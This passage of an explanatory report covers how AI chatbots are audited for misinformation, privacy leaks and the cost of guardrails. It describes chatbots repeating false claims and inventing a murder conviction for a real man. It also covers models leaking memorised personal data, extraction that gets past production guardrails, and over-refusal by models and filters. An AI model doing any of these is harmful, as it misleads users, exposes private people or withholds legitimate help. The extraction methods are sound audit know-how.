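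These calculations use the same answers, and the choice between them depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The rise from 18% to 35% matters most for someone who will act on whatever the chatbot tells them. The lost answers also matter for someone who would otherwise have searched the web.

The share of false answers among answered questions is also hard to compare with 2024, since the chatbots probably declined the harder questions that year. NewsGuard links the change to web search, because chatbots that used to point out their training cutoff now look up recent events and sometimes rely on bad sources. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access and answering more often also made chatbots more accurate on some prompts. If the chatbots handled the other 69% of prompts as before, the 31% they used to leave unanswered split into 17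 points of false answers and 14 points of debunks, so they got more than half of those prompts wrong.

The published totals also combine the three kinds of prompt. Some non-responses in 2024 may have been refusals to help the "malign actor", which guardrails are meant to produce. Fewer such refusals would be a loss if chatbots complied with the requests instead, but an improvement if they explained why the claim was false. Separate totals for each kind of prompt would show which happened.

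The result also depends on which months are compared. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the share of false answers fell from 30% to 20%, and debunks rose from 41% to 75%. Those two editions alone suggest a clear improvement, but a month later NewsGuard reported a near-doubling of false answers. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% in January 2026. The May 2026 edition again tested eleven chatbots on ten claims, but NewsGuard's public page gives no rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the report. The public figures therefore show large swings and no steady trend.

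### How much can 30 answers show?

NewsGuard usually withholds the scores of individual chatbots. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that naming the worst performer would distract from a problem that the whole industry shares. Sampling error is a better reason for withholding them. When the company published individual scores in August 2025, The Decoder reported that Claude and Gemini did best, with false claims in 10% and 16.67% of answers. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so they differed by only two false answers, three for Claude and five for Gemini.

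A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three false answers out of 30, this is (0.100 + 0.064 ± 0.125) / 1.128, or about 3% to 26%. For five, it is 7% to 34%. The two ranges overlap so much that nobody can tell from these answers which chatbot is more reliable. A chatbot with 12 false answers has a range of 25% to 58%, so it is very likely worse than one with three. Even a chatbot with a perfect score could have a true rate as high as 11%. Perplexity had a perfect score in August 2024, and a year later it repeated false claims in almost half of its answers. Chance alone can't explain so large a change, though a harder set of claims could explain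 part of it.

These ranges are too narrow because the 30 answers are not independent. They concern only ten claims, with three answers about each, much as Gao and colleagues had four pairs of applicants per job advertisement. In the extreme case, where all three answers about a claim always agree, the auditor has only ten observations, and one failure in ten gives a range of 2% to 40%.

The industry-wide rate of 35% has the same weakness, because the chatbots all face the same ten claims and some claims are much more convincing than others. Its margin of error is therefore wider than the 5 points or so either way that 300 independent answers would give. Suppose the share of answers repeating a claim varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over ten claims then has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. The difference between two editions with different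 claims has a standard error of about 9 points, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points either way. On that assumption, the choice of claims could explain the whole rise from 18% to 35%. The true spread may be smaller, and NewsGuard could show how large it is by publishing its results for each claim.

Adding chatbots does not solve this, and extra wordings of the same claim help only a little. An auditor would need about 140 unrelated claims to measure a true rate of 10% to within 5 points. Larger tests can separate models that differ widely. De la Fuente and colleagues graded 150 English answers to voters' questions for each model and found that 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete (range 83% to 93%), against 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's (range 56% to 71%). They warn against reading the gaps as exact because they asked each question only once.

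### Contested claims and ordinary use

A larger sample of the same kind of claim would still be a poor measure of everyday reliability. NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims chosen because they are false and currently spreading, and it writes two of every three prompts as if from a user who already believes the claim or wants others to believe it. NewsGuard argues that such users exist and that chatbots should be tested where the stakes are highest. That is a good argument for a stress test, but the result is not an error rate for chatbots in general. If one question in a thousand concerned a claim of this kind, a 35% rate would mean 35 repeated falsehoods in every 100,000 answers. The audit does not cover the other 99,900 answers, which might contain many errors or few.

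Asking directly about a disputed point can also make a model look better than it is. In Utah, voters must write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail, the kind a voter who has never heard of the rule would ask. The rule mattered to those questions too, but only 4 of 36 answers explained it.

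The age of a claim also affects an audit's results. NewsGuard acknowledges that anyone who repeats its tests weeks later will probably get different answers, because reliable reporting will have appeared by then. Testing new claims therefore measures how a chatbot responds when good sources are scarce. If the claims are old, the audit measures whether the chatbot finds and uses existing corrections.

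### What other tests found

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports an experiment that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, and every chatbot corrected the premise, since Russia had shelled it. On average, chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and NPR concluded that they "did surprisingly well".

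That is almost exactly the result NewsGuard had reported for July 2025, when chatbots debunked 75% of claims and the company counted the other 25% as failures. NPR's questions were easier because none asked for help writing propaganda and some of the stories were months old. NPR's verdict was more favourable mainly because it compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which NewsGuard's monitor does not do. NPR put the same questions to the search engines and counted a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed to challenge the story less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google replied that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links.

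This kind of comparison is useful because people who stop using chatbots will look for information elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured what people believed before and after they researched political issues. Their beliefs became more accurate by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or an internet search. The experiment covered one country, one election and short sessions with a handful of models, but it measured the effect on people's beliefs, which an audit can't do by counting false answers.

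Two tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact show how much an audit's results depend on the questions asked. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several models repeated the misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, staff asked five chatbots the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive subjects. They typically erred by presenting old figures as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

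Full Fact scored five criteria: factuality, consistency, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. It could score consistency only because it repeated the questions. A single round would have recorded either the wrong answer or the right one and missed that the chatbot gave both. Repeating the same 22 questions is a good test of whether a chatbot's answers are stable, but it provides little evidence about the range of subjects on which the chatbot is reliable.

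The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a much broader test of news answers. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but this figure includes problems other than inaccuracy. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and missing context 14%, while 20% had significant accuracy problems, which in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* include outdated information. More than half of the answers with a significant problem therefore had no major inaccuracy. The judges were experienced journalists, but they had an interest in the result because they worked for the kind of organisation whose reporting chatbots summarise.

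An audit's overall failure rate can be much higher than its rate of factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections "failed" on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

### Why nobody can rank the error rates

The share of faulty answers about elections is 1% or 90%, depending on the test. Most of that difference comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted as a fault, so a chatbot with 10% faulty answers in one test may be no better than one with 30% in another.

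An audit's error rate also depends on whether it counts individual claims or whole answers. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries, or 11%, lacked support in the cited sources. If a summary contains five claims and errors are independent, the chance that at least one lacks support is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%. Counting whole answers therefore makes longer ones, such as voter guides, look worse. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) tested more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for The Washington Post and found invented races and misidentified candidates. In 48% of cases the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in, a fault that a test of single questions might never reveal.

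Counting only serious errors can change the rate just as much. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI services for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which are closer to ordinary use than NewsGuard's prompts. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, but only 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

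Non-responses complicate this test too. The services gave no usable answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A service that often declines to answer in Spanish could have a low rate of false answers and still be of little use to Spanish speakers. De la Fuente and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the share of answers that were accurate and complete, 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

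In the seven-service test, Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three of its voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The test also led to a dispute about which product the researchers had tested. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), NPR reported Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test went through its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The non-profit answered that it had got comparable results on the web version.

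Anthropic's objection has some force, and it also applies to Tonneau and colleagues' bias results for GPT-5.2. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, which they caution may lack the consumer products' election safeguards. Election experts who tested models in 2024 acknowledged the same limitation in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers*. Claude's two poor results through the developer interface are therefore weaker evidence about the consumer chatbot than they seem. They still matter to anyone using a product that another company has built on the model without adding safeguards. To settle the dispute, an auditor could send the same questions to the developer interface and the consumer chatbot on the same day, several times each, and publish the paired results. The results would need to be dated because a chatbot's answers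 can change. Microsoft, for example, told NPR that it had already improved Copilot's election answers.

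## How can an audit measure harm to privacy?

A chatbot can harm someone's privacy with a correct answer, such as their home address, so an audit needs to do more than check answers against the facts. It needs to test whether the model reproduces personal data from its training text, invents damaging stories about real people, or works out someone's age or home town from writing that mentions neither. It also needs to check whether the product, or the company behind it, leaks what users type or reuses it to train the next model. Most of the research concerns training data, where the methods are the most exact but the hardest for outside auditors to apply.

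### False statements about real people

Of these harms, invented stories are the closest to ordinary misinformation. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it described him as a convicted murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the story also included his real home town, which could make it more believable to people who knew him. noyb, a digital rights group, filed a complaint under European data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

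Fact-checkers have no reference answers for private individuals, so an auditor could recruit volunteers, ask the chatbot about each of them by name, and let them check the answers. The sample would have to be large, because even if the chatbot invented no crimes about 1,000 volunteers, it could still do so for as many as 3 in 1,000 people. The auditor should also repeat the test with web search switched off. Dawn (2025) reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could search the internet, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system.

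### Planting a secret before training

The most precise way to measure memorisation is to plant a secret in the training data and then look for it in the trained model. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed this test in *The Secret Sharer*, when language models were far smaller. In one experiment, they trained a model on five megabytes of financial news plus a single sentence containing a social security number. The model was much smaller than the news data, so it could not have stored all of it. Yet when the researchers typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest.

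To get a score, the tester plants a sentence such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, the tester works out how probable the model considers the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers, and ranks them from most to least probable. The score, called exposure, depends on the rank of the number that was really there:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

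For a billion possibilities, the first term is 29.9, so a true number ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits, the maximum. One ranked 1,000th scores about 20. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains that if the model has memorised nothing, the true number will on average rank about halfway down the list, which gives a score of about 1. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses that somebody with access to the model would need.

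A secret can have a high exposure without being shown to users. Carlini and colleagues planted a number beginning with 2, and it ranked first out of a billion. But the model's most probable first digit was 0, so someone who typed only the opening words would have got a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses planted codes to study later training on smaller datasets, therefore reports separately whether the model writes the code.

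*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used planted text to test what makes models memorise more. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and inserted biographies, court cases and chat logs into the training data up to 256 times. The larger models memorised a text after fewer repetitions, and models memorised less when the training data contained five times as much other text. At least in the smaller models, texts inserted only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more than those spread throughout.

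The results also depended on how much the tester already knew. Given most of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on less text almost always supplied a missing detail once it had been trained on that biography 16 times. It did much worse when given only the person's name. An auditor who types names into a chatbot and gets nothing back could therefore miss much of what the model has stored.

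### Continuing a real passage

An auditor who arrives after training can't plant test passages in the training data, but can use real passages from it if the text is available. In a prefix test, the auditor gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether the model continues with the original words.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran this test on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). All came from the Pile, a public collection of text used to train a family of research models called Pythia. The researchers gave each model up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) that preceded the item in the original document. Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but fewer than 5% of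 the phone numbers. The smallest model tested, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7% of the items. A 2021 study by Carlini and others also linked memorisation in GPT-2 to model size, as well as to how often a text appeared in the training data.

Like most prefix tests, this one gave the model a single try and always took the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a test can miss a memorised passage. In one example, the model ranked the correct token second at one point, took the wrong one and never returned to the original text. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, as in most chatbots, it would have produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

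They therefore calculate the chance that a passage appears at least once in several tries. If it appears with probability q in one try, the chance that it appears at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage on each try, it has a 63% chance of reproducing it at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. On 10,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, which are also in the Pile, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of the passages in the single-try test and 9.04% with enough tries.

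An auditor who can see the probability of each token needs only one pass through the passage to make this calculation. An auditor who sees only the model's answers has to sample them hundreds or thousands of times. The number of tries to allow depends on the data. A thief can check whether a credit card number works, so even one success in a thousand attempts is useful to the thief. An auditor should therefore be much stricter about personal details than about stock phrases.

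### Memory or a good guess?

A model can also produce the right words without having memorised them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that every extraction test needs a comparison with similar text that the model has never seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate they calculated from unseen passages was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been good prediction. When the model had to supply 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones.

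Most personal details are short, so an audit may mistake a model's correct guess for a memorized detail. A model that has learned how a company forms its email addresses may guess one from an employee's name, but it can hardly guess a random phone number. Subramani and colleagues did not compare their results with details absent from the training data, so their figure for email addresses may include some correct guesses. A sensible auditor would report each type of data separately and run the same test on people who were not in the training data.

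Some apparent leaks contain no real person's data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model prompted for an email address almost always writes something in the right format, whether or not the address exists. The researchers therefore counted only addresses they found in the training data. In 5,000 replies to a blank email header, GPT-J-6B, an older open model, produced 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in that data.

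### From research models to working chatbots

Researchers often use old or small models for these tests because the training data is public, which is rarely true of commercial models. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) included a newer and larger model, OLMo 3 32B. They measured how much training text models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it by searching the full training data for matches with every output. Across three models, 0.4% to 0.9% of the continuations of everyday sentences contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, compared with 9% to 13.6% in prefix tests.

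With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced such a passage 41.4% of the time. Most of the long matches the researchers inspected were code and coding exercises, which are less sensitive than personal records. All three models had been pre-trained but not post-trained, and the researchers warn that post-training could raise or lower the results. They describe their method as a research measurement rather than an audit instrument, because a low score does not show that any particular document is safe.

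Post-training and other guardrails do not reliably stop a model from reproducing memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered thousands of words of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from each of four commercial models of 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3). The longest single passage ran to 9,070 words. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in part, so this result is poor evidence of how easily the same models would reveal a private person's address. But it does show that an auditor should not take a model's refusal to reproduce a text as proof that the model no longer contains it.

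### Was this text in the training data?

With membership inference, an auditor tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, for instance if the data came from patients of an HIV clinic. The simplest tests rely on a model's tendency to predict text it was trained on slightly better than other text.

Researchers usually score these tests by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen outside one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Several studies reported about 0.8, but they had taken the training texts from before the model's cutoff date and the outside texts from after it, so a test could do well by detecting newer topics and wording. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) recount in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets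 and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that such tests often barely beat guessing in controlled comparisons.

The researchers then tried LiRA, a much stronger test. The tester trains many reference models similar to the audited model, some with the text in question and some without, and checks which group the audited model resembles. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion weights. Under normal training conditions, the AUC was still below 0.7. It passed 0.7 in some experiments under unusual conditions, such as training a model on the same data several times.

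Even a better test could mislead an auditor if few of the candidate texts were in the training data. Suppose a test correctly flags 10% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of others. If 100 of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training data, it would flag 10 of those and 99 of the rest, so about nine in ten of its positive results would be wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's positive results became much less reliable under realistic conditions, and recommended using it to rank texts by risk rather than to pick out individual ones.

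The strong test also takes a lot of computing time. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) puts it at 932 hours on one graphics processor for a model with about 1 billion weights and half a billion tokens of training text. OLMo 3 32B has about 32 times as many weights and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. If the time grew in proportion to both, the same test would take more than 300 million processor-hours. The paper's faster method takes about five hours on the smaller model, but it estimates a model's overall vulnerability, and the auditor needs texts known to be inside and outside the training data. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining reference models as the main obstacle to using the stronger tests in routine audits.

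Membership and extraction are different risks. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership test, rated most likely to be training data in one experiment, 713 were. But extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. A hospital needs a membership test if it is worried about revealing who its patients are, and an extraction test if it is worried about its records appearing in a chatbot's answers.

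### Why a clean result proves little

An auditor may fail to extract a passage because it was not in the training data, because the model did not memorise it, or because the auditor's prompts did not bring it out. Cooper and colleagues show how much an auditor could miss by comparing *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author that was not. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the newer book. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would probably come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage.

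Memorised text that a model does not reveal is a smaller risk to the public for now, but later training can make it easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, studied three models that had memorised email addresses but rarely revealed them. After they trained the models further on facts containing no personal data, the models revealed more of the addresses. The increase was largest in the biggest model, which had 671 billion weights. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after each substantial update, even if the provider says it added no personal data.

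*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025), drawing on an opinion by European data-protection authorities, describes an audit meant to show that the likelihood of leaking personal data is insignificant. A company can't prove this to a regulator with extraction tests alone, because those tests establish a minimum amount of memorisation but no maximum.

### A guarantee instead of a test

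Differential privacy does provide a maximum. The company limits how much any single training example can change the model and adds random noise during training, so that the result would be nearly the same without that example. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one example, M is the training method and S is any set of possible results. The method has (ε, δ)-differential privacy, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, if:

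Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. If ε is 1, including an example in the training data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely, plus a small allowance, δ. This holds for any prompts an attacker uses and after any further training on other data. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, differentially private training was the only method that completely removed memorisation of the planted secrets.

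The guarantee covers one example, but the same person's details may appear in many. For ten examples, the limit of 2.7 becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too high to offer much protection. Protection is therefore weakest for details that are repeated often, which are also the ones models memorise best. An auditor should ask for both the value of ε and the definition of one example.

Few companies train large models with differential privacy, mainly because the noise it adds makes a model worse. The noise hides details found in only a few documents, whether they are private addresses or obscure facts. When Google released *VaultGemma* in 2025, it was the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start, with 1 billion weights. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of its writing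 with that of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 50.4%, while GPT-2, a model from 2019, averaged 39.1%. VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 on AI topics. Google also trained it on the data used for the older Gemma 2, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3. Still, a company that uses differential privacy to protect personal data may well get a model that produces more false statements.

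### Guessing private facts from ordinary text

A model can also infer personal details from text that a user gives it, and neither a memorisation test nor differential privacy covers this. For example, a user who complains about a particular tram line and mentions a school reunion has given clues to their city and age. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Staab and others were the first to study this ability in language models, and they found that anonymising the text beforehand gave only limited protection.

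To test whether a model can infer private traits, an auditor collects writing by people whose traits are known, asks the model to infer those traits, and calculates the share of correct answers. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used invented social media profiles with text and images, each with 12 private traits to infer. The six models it tested were more accurate than human participants. Invented profiles avoid exposing real people's information, but they may contain more obvious clues than real profiles.

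The score also needs a baseline. If 70% of the writers are men, a model that always answers "male" is right 70% of the time without inferring anything. Accuracy can also vary greatly with the trait and the clue. For example, Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost never identified Black users from their past conversations.

Small clues can be enough to identify someone when they are combined. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model internet access and had it identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. The model identified people with high precision, matching what would take a human investigator hours. As in tests for misinformation, an auditor should report refusals separately.

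### What happens to the words users type

Some assistants now remember what users tell them and write messages to other people on their behalf. *InferPriv* (2026) examines whether recipients can infer sensitive facts about the user from these messages, even when the task is harmless. An assistant that knows about a user's chemotherapy might ask to move a meeting because of "treatment". An auditor could give the assistant the same writing task with and without access to its memory, then check whether readers learn more about the user from the message written with memory.

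The company's own systems can also leak private details. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested Clio, Anthropic's tool that is meant to summarise conversations with Claude without including private details. Even in the baseline condition, names appeared in its summaries in about 7.6% of cases. These were mostly names that are also places, such as Austin or Virginia, so a test that used only unambiguous names would have made the tool look safer than it is.

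A company that trains a model on users' words can check for leaks by adding random phrases to the training data and testing whether the model memorizes them. Google did this with Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues inserted random phrases between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences of words. The phrases inserted least often had no measurable effect. Even a phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which means it was about a thousand times likelier than a random phrase. It was still very unlikely to appear as a suggestion.

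That was reassuring for users, but it is a problem for outside auditors. They could type invented codes into a chatbot and look for them in the next version of the model, but a few codes among billions of sentences would probably leave no trace even if the company had trained on every conversation. To find out whether it had, an auditor would need to see the company's records of its training data.

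## Do guardrails reduce these harms, and what do they cost?

Guardrails work best on harms that are visible in a single piece of text, such as a request for a fake health article or a phone number in an answer. They are weaker against a biased hiring decision or a wrong voting deadline, because these look like ordinary answers until someone compares them with other answers or with the facts. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, use the word "guardrail" only for programs that check a finished model's inputs and outputs. Companies also try to reduce harms through their choice of training text, and try to remove things a model has already learned.

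### Cleaning the training data

Models memorise repeated passages best, so deleting repeats protects privacy. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. But this leaves near-copies in the data. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten slightly different versions of a passage in a model's training data. Changing four tokens in each version barely weakened memorisation, lowering the AUC of a membership test from 0.90 to 0.87. De-duplication may also leave the same fact in other words. Wei and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased biographies. When the biographies appeared often enough, a tester who knew only a person's name could extract details more accurately than from a model trained on exact copies.

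A company can also delete personal details directly from its training data. Subramani and colleagues note that people who build training sets have largely ignored this step. Those who do it mostly search for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address, because running a model over that much text is too expensive.

Deleting one person's details from training data can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained models further on text containing email addresses, each of which appeared once. When they removed some addresses and retrained, the models memorised others they had not memorised before. Adding addresses raised memorisation of others by up to 7.5 times. A broad clean-up before training should therefore help even people whose details it misses, while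 removing people's details one person at a time may shift the risk to somebody else.

Filtering abusive text out of training data is meant to reduce representational harm, but it can also remove text by or about the groups it should protect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which such filters disproportionately removed African American English, which makes up as little as 0.007% of documents in some major datasets. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters on sentences from the web. A widely used list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Both rates are high partly because the sample included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. None of the four detects private information or factual errors,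 so this kind of filtering does little for privacy or accuracy.

### Post-training and standing instructions

Post-training can make a model refuse requests for disinformation, as Claude 2 apparently did in 2023. The drawback is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology research questions and added 15 control requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. Eight models refused the control requests at least 95% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused them at most 1.3% of the time. A low refusal rate on legitimate biology questions is therefore not evidence of good judgement in those three models, because they also rarely refuse requests they should. All the refusals from Anthropic's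 models in this test came from a filter outside the model, so a test of refusals may not measure post-training at all.

Refusing more often also reduces false answers to ordinary questions, but NewsGuard's figures on non-responses suggest that it reduces useful answers too. A low error rate alone therefore does not show that a chatbot is useful.

Correcting a bias can create the reverse one, which may be why several newer models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit favoured Black names. Companies may train models mainly against the best-known prejudice and include few examples that penalise the opposite one. An auditor should therefore report the direction of every gap, since a test only for discrimination against Black applicants would miss discrimination against White ones. Correction can also reduce open prejudice but leave hidden prejudice in place. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a study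 in which models described African Americans relatively positively when the text named their race, but made negative judgements when only dialect hinted at it.

Standing instructions are the easiest guardrail to add, since a deployer only has to write a few sentences. But they failed to prevent bias in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring test and did not close the pay gap that Keita and colleagues found.

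### How a filter works

A filter checks each request, each answer or both, and flags what breaks the rules. A conventional filter learns from thousands of examples that people have marked as safe or unsafe, so a company that changes its rules has to retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a free, downloadable filter that instead takes the deployer's written policy along with the text to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning.

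A hospital could write a rule that its chatbot must not tell patients to change a dose without first speaking to a clinician. A filter would compare each draft answer with the rule. The hospital would decide whether to block an answer that fails, pass it to a nurse or just record it. If the rule proved too strict, the hospital could edit its wording without retraining anything.

This flexibility requires more computing. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing. OpenAI also found that a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a strict test in which the filter applies several policies to one text and must get all of them right. The larger version did so in 46.3% of cases and the smaller one in 43.6%. A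 filter that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would score about 47%, so a low score on this test can still reflect fairly high accuracy on each policy.

A filter can block a request for disinformation, an insult or, if its policy covers this, someone's home address. It can't detect that a chatbot recommends fewer women for interview, because no single rejection shows the pattern. It will also let through a wrong election date unless it has the correct date to check against.

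### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. A million requests contain 1,000 harmful ones, of which the filter catches 950 and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then:

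share of flags that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)) = 950 / 10,940 ≈ 8.7%

The false-alarm rate matters most here, and 1% is optimistic for some filters. *PGuard* (2026) found that several versions of a new filter flagged 3.69% to 5.05% of ordinary harmless requests on average. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per million requests | Flags that are right |
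|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 3.69% | 36,863 | 2.5% |
| 5.05% | 50,450 | 1.8% |

Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does. If half the requests in a test were harmful, 99% of the flags from the filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct.

A second check can reduce false alarms. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast filters to pick out relevant text and a slower reasoning filter to review it. If a second filter had the same error rates as the one in the example and their mistakes were unrelated, about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct, but about 98 harmful requests would be missed instead of 50. Real filters probably misjudge some of the same wording, so the gain would be smaller.

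Over-refusal tests use harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The filter in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.80% of these. On two similar test sets, the versions of *PGuard* flagged between 6.12% and 15.35%, a larger share than in ordinary traffic. An auditor should report the rates for both over-refusal tests and ordinary traffic, because the tests show which kinds of harmless requests a filter gets wrong but not how often this affects users.

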